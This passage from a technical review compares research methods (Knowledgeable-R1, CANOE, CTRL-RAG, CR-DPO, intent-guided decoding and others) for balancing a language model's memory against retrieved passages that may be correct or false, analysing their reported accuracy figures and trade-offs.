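According to the abstract, Knowledgeable-R1 achieves its gains "without degradation when the retrieved context is fully accurate". This is true compared with the untrained models, since all four models tested were more accurate with correct passages after training, by 3.6 to 19.1 points. But Knowledgeable-R1 was less accurate than GRPO with correct passages in 9 of 12 cases. The table shows the difference between Knowledgeable-R1 and GRPO in percentage points.

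| Model | Correct, multi-hop | Correct, multi-conflict | Correct, single-hop | False, multi-hop | False, multi-conflict | False, single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −4.8 | −10.8 | −1.4 | +8.9 | +13.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.9 | +17.0 | +17.6 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | +0.5 | −2.6 | +13.8 | +5.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −3.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +1.3 | +1.6 |

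Averages over all questions understate how much less often Llama accepts corrections after Knowledgeable-R1 than after GRPO. On multi-hop questions, its accuracy with correct passages was 78.05% after GRPO and 73.76% after Knowledgeable-R1, a difference of 4.3 points. The researchers report separate accuracy figures for the questions that the untrained model could answer unaided, so the rate at which the model accepted correct passages on the remaining questions can be calculated. It was about 70.6% after GRPO and 65.2% after Knowledgeable-R1, a difference of 5.4 points.

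Knowledgeable-R1 therefore seems to overcorrect relative to GRPO, but not relative to the untrained model. On the multi-conflict set, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted about 60% of corrections, compared with 69% after Knowledgeable-R1 and 72% after GRPO. The added memory objectives made the gain from training slightly smaller. The untrained model is easy to beat, because the tests require an exact match and training teaches the expected answer format.

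The tradeoff can still be worthwhile. With Qwen2.5-7B on multi-hop questions, Knowledgeable-R1 is more accurate than GRPO overall if more than about 13% of passages are false. With the 3-billion-parameter model on the multi-conflict set, the threshold is about 44%, and few retrievers probably return that many false passages.

The abstract's gain of 22.89% in counterfactual scenarios is the average for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the untrained model could answer from memory. Over all questions with false passages, the gain was 12.7 points.

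None of these tests uses facts that changed after the model's training, so a wrong answer from memory may be a guess rather than outdated information.

### Adjusting the weights and the share of false passages

A developer can recover the performance lost on correct passages by giving context answers more weight. In an appendix, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports results for several weightings with Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-conflict set. The three numbers in each weighting are the weights for memory answers, context answers and reused memory answers.

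| Weights | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 (default) | 75.51% | 37.34% |
| 1:2:1 | 78.04% | 32.73% |
| 0:1:1 | 75.68% | 35.53% |
| 0:1:0 (GRPO) | 77.36% | 19.74% |

Doubling the weight of context answers (1:2:1) raised accuracy with correct passages slightly above GRPO's and kept about three quarters of the gain with false passages. The researchers chose equal weights as the default because they prioritized resistance to false passages. A developer with a reliable retriever would have reason to choose 1:2:1.

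Another appendix reports an experiment on the multi-hop set that varies the share of false passages in the training data. Before training, the model scored 65.7% when given correct passages and 13.5% when given false ones.

| False passages in training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, Knowledgeable-R1 | False, GRPO | False, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
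| 25% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

The researchers argue that the method learns a decision boundary rather than the share of bad passages in its data, because it beats GRPO even when 99% of the passages are correct. But its advantage is then only 3 points, compared with 17 points when half the passages are false. How much the model resists false passages therefore depends on how often it sees them in training.

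For both methods, accuracy with correct passages rose as the share of false passages grew, which is evidence against a simple account of overcorrection. One possible reason is that training on the true answers taught the model some of the facts it later needed. Another is that the data kept many questions that the model could answer only with a correct passage.

### CANOE's rewards for following the passage

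In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use GRPO for the opposite purpose. Their method, CANOE, trains a model to give the passage's answer whether or not that answer is true. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write 10,000 passages and questions. Half of the passages are counterfactual. Of the rest, 2,000 state the answer plainly, 2,000 require several steps of reasoning, and 1,000 mix text from several examples.

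The model first reasons, then writes a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short one. For a question about Super Mario's country of origin, the long answer might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan". The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

$$
R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}
$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the short answer matches the passage's answer. $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the model can produce the expected short answer when asked the question again with its long answer in place of the passage. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required structure. The proxy reward matters because GRPO with short answers alone taught the model to copy fragments of the passage, even when the task called for a summary. That model scored 23.5 for quality on long responses, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

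The table gives accuracy before and after CANOE. FiQA has the same questions as ConFiQA but with correct passages, and FollowRAG uses noisier passages from realistic retrieval.

| Test | Expected answer | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | False | 58.2% | 80.9% | 61.0% | 75.2% |
| FaithEval | False | 52.0% | 74.6% | 56.1% | 70.5% |
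| FiQA | True | 59.3% | 84.9% | 68.4% | 83.5% |
| FollowRAG | True | 44.8% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 50.2% |

CANOE made both models better at using correct passages and much more likely to repeat false ones. The answers that earned 80.9% on ConFiQA would count as errors in the tests of Knowledgeable-R1. Training doesn't seem to have overwritten the models' memory, since Si and colleagues found that they answered factual questions without a passage about as accurately afterward.

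The paper also reports that CANOE surpasses GPT-4o on the overall score. Much of that lead comes from tests that reward false answers. GPT-4o gave ConFiQA's false answer only 42.7% of the time, but it scored 57.8% on FollowRAG, higher than both models in the table.

Most of the improvement may not require false passages. Llama's average accuracy on short answers was 51.9% before training, 67.8% when factual training examples replaced the counterfactual ones, and 73.1% with the full method. A developer who wants to counter overcorrection could accept the smaller gain to avoid rewarding false answers.

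### CTRL-RAG's reward for depending on a document

CANOE can't tell whether a right answer came from the passage or from memory, except when the passage is false. CTRL-RAG measures this directly by removing a document and checking how much less likely the answer becomes. Let $S(y \mid D)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ given the question and all the documents $D$, and let $D^+$ be the documents that annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Tan and colleagues define the answer's evidential contribution as

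$$
E(y) = S(y \mid D) - \min_{d \in D^+} S(y \mid D \setminus \{d\}).
$$

The second term uses the document whose removal hurts the answer most. The contrastive likelihood reward is then

$$
R_{\text{CLR}}(y) =
\begin{cases}
E(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } E(y) > \tau \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\tau$ a threshold that filters out small or negative contributions. Without the division by $\sqrt{T}$, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers.

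Suppose a 16-token answer has a log-probability of −4 with all the documents and −12 without the key document. That document's contribution is 8, and the reward is 8/4 = 2. A model that already knows the answer might assign it −4 with the key document and −4.5 without it, so the contribution is only 0.5 and the reward is at most 0.125.

An answer can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong, so they also tried a combined reward. They rescale $R_{\text{CLR}}$ to run from 0 to 1 within each group and multiply it by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer in each group that depends least on the documents therefore gets no reward, even if it is right.

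They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on question answering, then applied GRPO with different rewards. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, with and without written reasoning.

| Reward | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 30B, reasoning | 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| Correctness | 83.6% | 77.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Correctness and citations | 83.9% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
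| Contrastive | 83.8% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Contrastive × correctness | 85.0% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 83.1% |

The contrastive reward helped, although the correctness reward alone had already produced much of the gain. PRGB tests faithfulness by replacing familiar facts with placeholders. The 8B model without reasoning scored 76.6% on it with either reward, so Tan and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim of a lead of more than 3 points in every comparison.

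The models learned to use documents more without becoming worse at recall. On one set of tests, a trained model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, while Qwen's instruction-tuned 30B model scored 72.0% and 29.1%. If both models kept 95% of their unaided right answers when given documents, their acceptance rates (the share of unaided wrong answers that became right with documents) would be about 79% and 63%.

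Tan and colleagues acknowledge that when a document is false, CTRL-RAG's reward may penalize a right answer from memory that contradicts the document. The method therefore suits a system with trustworthy documents, where ignoring a correct document does more harm than following a false one.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same noisy data

These methods differ in their data as well as their rewards, so comparing their results doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is safer than fine-tuning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to train three reasoning models on one dataset, NoisyInstruct. Its questions come with different combinations of distracting text and helpful hints, or with neither.

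The plain version of GRPO rewards right answers and correct formatting. A second version adds a rationale-aware reward, or RARE, when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. Another model checks this by comparing that part with the known helpful information. RARE therefore rewards the model for finding that information, which a reward for the final answer alone does not do.

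They tested the models on 11 sets of questions and tasks, including retrieval, mathematics and tool use. The table shows the average with hard distractors, which are related to the question but don't help answer it.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

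GRPO improved all three models, while SFT made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier skills. If they are right, SFT caused general damage rather than overcorrection. The drop in Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 14.4 to 9.3 fits this explanation.

The size of these differences depends partly on the use of the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The Llama model averaged only 6.3 before training, mainly because it scored 0.8 on one tool-use test. With random documents as distractors, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after RARE, but the 11 scores it lists average to about 44.6. The lower figure would still be the best result in its group.

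Si and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Llama-3-8B on their 10,000 CANOE examples. Fine-tuning cut its FollowRAG accuracy from 44.8% to 21.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 3.6 points from fine-tuning. GRPO trains a model on its own answers, which probably disturbs its other abilities less than imitating someone else's.

After training with RARE, the models also scored higher on clean inputs, so they still used their context. But Lee and colleagues included only irrelevant distractors, so the tests don't show whether the models would follow a correct passage that contradicts an answer they would otherwise give with high confidence.

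### Answers that training never sees succeed

It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning itself makes an ordinary language model more likely to stick to its beliefs, because nobody knows exactly how strong those beliefs are or should be. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games whose probabilities the researchers had set.

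In one game, a key opens a locked chest on 80% of attempts. In a share $\nu$ of chests, however, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed $k$ times, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$
\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.
$$

If $\nu$ is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

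Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching these probabilities. After GRPO, the figures were 10% and 77%. Training had made the models more likely to keep their belief when the evidence was weak and to abandon it when the evidence was strong.

This worked only if the models already switched often enough. Models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups when the original games included a switch after two failures in 1 of 23 decisions, but in none of 90 runs when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, GRPO cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

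Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups likely to contain at least one winning switch. If one attempt at problem $i$ wins by switching with probability $q_i$, each group has $N$ attempts, and training shows each problem $r$ times, the expected number is

$$
D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right).
$$

A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80. When the total number of attempts was fixed, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, so many small groups are better than a few large ones. More training also made rare switches learnable. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch in the games where none had before.

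The same limit could make overcorrection hard to reverse. Suppose a model that reads a correct report about Harris follows it only once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise answers Biden. About 0.8% of groups of eight answers would contain a success, so it would take about 4,400 groups to get 35 successful ones. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games, but any group without a success gives GRPO no training signal. Knowledgeable-R1 doesn't help here, because the memory answers it adds are also Biden.

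A developer could first fine-tune such a model on corrections, so that it sometimes gives the right answer before reinforcement learning begins. It also helps to choose questions that the model gets right on some attempts but not all, as Tan and colleagues did for 90% of their reinforcement-learning data, because groups of answers are then more likely to include both right and wrong ones. A developer might also be able to reverse Knowledgeable-R1's approach by adding answers the model wrote when told to report only what the passage says.

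The games only loosely resemble RAG. The largest network had 85 million parameters, and the evidence was the player's own failed attempts instead of retrieved text. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the games on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, but it played too poorly for them to train it this way. Its individual decisions did show that it responded less to evidence when its belief was stronger. After a tool failed once, OLMo's final version switched 95% of the time when its belief in the tool was weak and 74% when it was strong.

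## Setting trust by confidence in the memory and in the source

In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' test, OLMo responded less to evidence when its belief was stronger. This is sensible if a model's stronger beliefs are more often true. When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the model has to weigh how reliable its memory is on such questions against how reliable the passages are.

### The odds that a surprising passage is right

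Let $p$ be the probability that the model's memory is right and $r$ the probability that the passage is right, and suppose their mistakes are independent. Only the passage is right with probability $r(1-p)$, and only the memory with probability $p(1-r)$. If both were right they would agree, so a conflict rules that case out. The odds in favor of the passage are therefore

$$
\frac{r(1-p)}{p(1-r)} .
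$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, the odds are 0.18 to 0.08 in favor of the passage. If one of the two is right, it is the passage 69% of the time. Both could also be wrong in different ways, with a probability of up to 0.02, which lowers the passage's chance to 64% at worst. The contradiction reduces the passage's credibility from its initial 90%, but the model should still follow the passage.

The odds favor the passage whenever $r$ is greater than $p$, even if the sources are not independent. If $b$ is the probability that both are right, the passage alone is right with probability $r-b$ and the memory alone with probability $p-b$, so the more reliable source is still more likely to be the one that is right. In the 1,000-question illustration, where $r$ was 0.9 and $p$ was 0.6, the odds were 360 to 60. A model that overcorrects behaves as if $r$ were lower than it is, or $p$ higher.

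### Confidence in an outdated answer

The rule fails for changed facts if the model uses its own confidence as $p$. A model can be sure of an answer that was true when it was trained but no longer is. Suppose an older model is 98% confident that Biden is the nominee. With $r = 0.9$, the rule gives a correct report that Harris is the nominee only a 16% chance of being right.

The model should first multiply its confidence by the probability that the fact still holds. If there is a 30% chance that the nominee has changed since training, $p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.69, and the report's chance of being right rises to 80%. The chance that a person's birthplace has changed is close to zero, so the same confidence would justify much more resistance. To make this adjustment, a model needs today's date, its training cutoff and some idea of how often facts of that kind change, none of which it can get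 from the probability it assigns to its answer.

That probability can also be too high for facts that haven't changed. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o gave its unaided answers an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% were right. On questions about recent news, the figures were 46.9% and 8.8%.

Even so, the models in that 2024 study relied on their confidence roughly as the rule suggests. They adopted the passage's answer less often when their unaided answer had a higher probability, with adoption falling by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for each 10-point rise in that probability. Models also adopted a passage's answer less often the further it was from their own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg unaided and accepted the correct 30 mg from a passage. It rejected altered passages that gave 3 mg or 300 mg, but accepted one that gave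 45 mg.

*ClashEval* also tried using these probabilities to correct the models. One method compared the model's probability for its unaided answer with that for its answer after reading the passage, and kept the more probable one. Answers given after reading a passage nearly always have high probabilities, so a second version compared percentiles instead. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also caused overcorrection. When only the passage was right, GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer in about 17% of cases, up from 4%. For Llama-3, the rate rose from 4% to about 38%. (The study's summary figures are half as large, apparently because they are shares of all conflicts, including those where only the memory was right.)

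The models tested there are old, but newer ones still have trouble deciding which sources to trust. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models and found that most could not effectively distinguish helpful from harmful outside information. Fine-tuning on varied combinations of user claims, documents and model knowledge significantly improved this ability.

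### Situated faithfulness

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) uses the term "situated faithfulness" for the goal of answering correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. The paper scores a model by averaging its accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with false ones. The second accuracy can't be expected to exceed the model's accuracy without a passage, because a false passage doesn't supply the answer.

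They paired every test question with both a correct and a false passage. Five of the six test sets had 300 questions each: TriviaQA, PopQA, NaturalQA, FreshQA and ClashEval. The sixth, RedditQA, had 176 questions, and its false passages were real Reddit posts containing mistakes. They compared two families of methods:

- In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model itself decides which source to trust. In the implicit version, the prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and the model simply answers. In the explicit version, the model produces one answer from memory and one from the passage, then writes out its reasons for trusting one of them.
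- In rule-based confidence reasoning, a fixed rule decides. For example, the system keeps the remembered answer if the model's confidence in it exceeds 50%, and otherwise uses the passage's answer.

The table averages their results over the six sets. CR-DPO is a training method they applied only to Llama-3-8B.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, correct | GPT-4o mini, false | Llama-3-8B, correct | Llama-3-8B, false |
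|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 93.3% | 10.1% | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 81.4% | 52.5% | 74.1% | 43.3% |
| Implicit reasoning | 91.6% | 46.2% | 86.4% | 25.0% |
| Explicit reasoning | 87.1% | 51.9% | 79.5% | 27.5% |
| CR-DPO | – | – | 82.5% | 42.3% |

For GPT-4o mini, a warning in the prompt produced most of the possible gain with false passages and lowered its score with correct ones by only 1.7 points. GPT-4o scored 92.6% with correct passages and 15.2% with false ones under the ordinary prompt. Self-guided reasoning raised the average of the two by 24.2 points. Llama-3-8B was worse at this kind of reasoning. In one case it correctly recalled that Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but accepted a false passage placing him in Philadelphia because the passage was detailed.

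The confidence threshold protected Llama-3-8B better but lowered its score by 17.7 points when the passages were correct. Huang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every dataset. Better calibration doesn't always help. A model that is right half the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

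CR-DPO (Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization) trains the model on its own explanations. If the model's unaided answer is wrong, the researchers give it a correct passage, tell it that the passage is right and ask it to explain why. This becomes the preferred explanation. They then tell it that its own answer is right, and the explanation it writes becomes the rejected one. If the unaided answer is right, they reverse the roles. The data therefore include both examples of accepting corrections and examples of resisting errors. The training loss is

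$$
L_{\text{CR-DPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}},
$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred explanation and $\alpha$ is 1. The added term directly raises the probability of the preferred explanation.

CR-DPO improved accuracy over explicit reasoning without training by about 3 points with correct passages and 15 with false ones. Training the model to give only the final answer, without writing out its reasoning, lowered the average score by 7.5 points. When the data came from a single dataset, training on GPT-4o's explanations gave worse results on five of the six sets than training on the model's own. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's explanations including facts that Llama-3-8B hadn't learned, which taught the smaller model to make things up.

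Compared with the ordinary prompt, however, the trained model still lost 9.3 points with correct passages. The loss was largest on FreshQA, which includes questions about fast-changing facts and was not in the training data. Asking the untrained model to weigh its confidence through explicit reasoning lowered accuracy there from 91.3% with the ordinary prompt to 66.0%, and CR-DPO raised it to 70.0%. Llama-3-8B answered 32.7% of these questions correctly unaided. If it kept 95% of those answers when given a correct passage, its acceptance rate was about 90% with the ordinary prompt and 58% after CR-DPO.

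A developer can estimate from these figures that CR-DPO beats the ordinary prompt, on average over the six sets, if more than about 23% of passages are false. On FreshQA, the threshold is about 44%.

### Why labeling doubtful facts backfired

Labeling retrieved text with the model's confidence in it can also lower accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, October 2026) tested this on contexts made of short facts from Wikidata, with three different wordings for the confidence label on each fact. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.4 points on every set of questions.

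The model judged the facts fairly well. In a separate check of 800 facts, it rated a random true fact above a random false one 87.5% of the time. But a low rating can mean either that the fact contradicts what the model knows or that the model has never seen it. About 14% of correct facts got low ratings, and the model then ignored them when answering. If 90 of 100 facts in a context were correct, about 13 correct facts would get low ratings, more than the 10 false ones.

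Deleting the facts the model rejected did no better than deleting the same number at random. Replacing them with facts from the model's memory raised accuracy by 4.8 to 6.8 points, but Pham Van and Tran abandoned this method too, partly because outdated memory could overwrite a correct, newer fact.

They argue that resolving a conflict takes a prior, meaning how often contexts are right in a given system, and evidence about which source is right in the case at hand. If $E$ is the evidence,

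$$
\frac{P(\text{passage right} \mid E)}{P(\text{memory right} \mid E)}
= \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} \times
\frac{P(E \mid \text{passage right})}{P(E \mid \text{memory right})} .
$$

Here $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are the shares of conflicts in which the context and the memory are right. If the two sources are independent, the odds rule gives their ratio. In the example with odds of 0.18 to 0.08, the passage is favored by a factor of 2.25. Suppose the passage also has a recent official source, and such a source is three times as common when the passage is right as when the memory is right. The odds then rise to 6.75, and the passage's chance of being right rises from 69% to 87%.

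How far a passage shifts a model's predictions is not useful evidence for deciding whether to trust the passage or the model's memory. AdaCAD, a decoding method, gives a passage more influence the larger this shift is. When the passage was false, the average strength AdaCAD applied with Llama-3.1-8B was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.345) or wrong (0.343).

Their alternative leaves the context unedited and attaches confidence to the model's own knowledge:

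1. The model reads the question and context and writes short notes on what it knows, including where it disagrees with the context. It does this six times, because it should repeat what it knows more consistently than what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and expresses this in words, such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
3. The model reads the context and the notes, then reports what each source supports and gives a conclusion.
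4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It gives the best one if its probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise abstains.

The user can also state $\pi$, the share of contexts expected to be right. The selector was trained with $\pi_0 = 0.25$, so for answers taken from the context it adjusts its estimate $P$ to $P'$:

$$
\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0, \qquad \operatorname{logit} x = \log\frac{x}{1-x} .
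$$

If the selector gives the context's answer a 40% chance and the user sets $\pi$ to 0.75, the chance rises to 86%. The system doesn't then lower the probability of the remembered answer, even though conflicting answers can't both be right. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge that this favors keeping the model's knowledge, and it could allow some overcorrection even at a high $\pi$.

They tested the system on GRACE, their own benchmark, which pairs each question with different versions of its context. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Astute RAG is an existing method that starts from the model's memory.

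| Method | Qwen3.5-35B, right context | Qwen3.5-35B, wrong context | Llama-3.1-8B, right context | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | −63.9 | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| AdaCAD | – | – | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| Notes and selector, π = 0.25 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 57.6 | −4.1 |

Across all four versions of the context, including one without the answer and one with both true and false facts, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama. The best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When the context was right, Qwen scored about 6 points lower with the system than with the ordinary prompt. A high $\pi$ raised that score to 73.3, above the ordinary prompt's, but at $\pi = 0.99$ the system did as badly as the ordinary prompt when the context was wrong.

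Results outside GRACE were mixed. On ClashEval's documents, Qwen scored 83.2 with unaltered documents, close to the ordinary prompt's 84.6, and improved from −71.7 to −36.1 with altered ones. Llama scored only 44.8 with unaltered documents, against 75.3 with the ordinary prompt, and raising $\pi$ barely helped. Pham Van and Tran traced this to a flaw that cut short some of the context's answers before they reached the selector. Llama's overall score still improved from −40.2 to −29.1, because 89% of the documents were altered and it did better on those. A method that never uses the document scored higher, at −9.5.

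On housing law questions, where Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Raising $\pi$ to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8.

The notes don't solve the problem of changed facts. A model with an outdated belief may write the same outdated note six times, and the system would treat the agreement as a sign that the model knows the answer. The user could raise $\pi$, but that would affect every question. A developer could set a higher $\pi$ for questions about office-holders and prices than for questions about birthplaces, though the experiments don't test this.

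### The user's purpose

So far, the aim has been to find the true answer, but some users only want to know what a document says. The right balance between memory and source also depends on which of these the user wants. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) makes this choice explicit in intent-guided decoding, an August 2026 method that requires no retraining. In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer only from the context. In truth mode, it tells the model that the context may mislead and that the factually correct answer takes priority.

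As it writes each word, the model makes three sets of predictions: one from the user's prompt, one from a prompt to follow the context and one from prompts without the context. The method combines them as

$$
p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)
\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda},
$$

where $v$ is a possible next token. A positive $\lambda$ shifts the answer toward the context and a negative one toward memory. When the context and memory predictions are similar, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes.

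The sign of $\lambda$ depends on the mode and on how concentrated each set of predictions is, a measure of confidence. Strict mode starts with a 90% preference for the context, so confidence in memory has to be more than nine times confidence in the context to reverse it. Truth mode starts at 30%, so confidence in the context has to be more than 2.3 times confidence in memory for the context to be preferred. A separate check can replace the answer with the remembered one if the model gives the remembered answer consistently, finds it at least three times as likely as the context's answer when the context is removed, and finds it at least as likely as the context's answer with the full prompt.

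A starting preference of 30% for the passage would suit a system whose passages are usually wrong when they conflict with memory. In the 1,000-question illustration, the passage was right in at least 78% of conflicts, so truth mode's starting preference would be far too low.

Jin and colleagues tested five models on three question sets with correct passages and three with false ones. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-14B.

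| Mode | Passages | Answer counted as right | Ordinary RAG | Intent-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Correct | The passage's | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Strict | False | The passage's | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| Truth | Correct | The true one | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Truth | False | The true one | 30.0% | 73.9% |

In truth mode, accuracy with correct passages fell in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost 4.8 points on average, but its acceptance rate may have fallen further. It answered about 45% of these questions correctly unaided, so if the whole loss came from the questions it got wrong unaided, its acceptance rate dropped by about 9 points. A stronger preference for memory recovered more true answers when passages were false but lost more accuracy when they were correct.

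They also retested the situated faithfulness methods. With Llama-3-8B in truth mode, the confidence threshold scored 53.6% with correct passages, compared with 83.7% for ordinary RAG. Explicit reasoning scored 9.1%, far below the 79.5% that Huang and colleagues had measured on other question sets. The model scored 44.8% without passages, so the 9.1% probably reflects failures in running the method or reading its answers rather than distrust of the passages.

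Instructions alone don't reliably set the balance between memory and context. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models to use only the context, to prefer the context but fall back on memory, or to prefer memory and use the context only when unsure. They tested each instruction with passages that matched the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. No model answered more than half of the questions correctly in all nine combinations, and the smaller Llama model came close to zero in some tests.

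When passages contradicted the models' memory in HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the instruction to use only the context lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10.2 points compared with the other instructions, but raised the Qwen models' accuracy by nearly 20 points. When the passages matched memory, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by up to 12.1 points. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen models had replied "I don't know" to at least 84% of the questions they got wrong only under this instruction, even though the answer was in the context.

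These scores measure only whether a model follows the instruction, so a model told to prefer memory would count as correct if it confidently answered Biden after reading the report about Harris.
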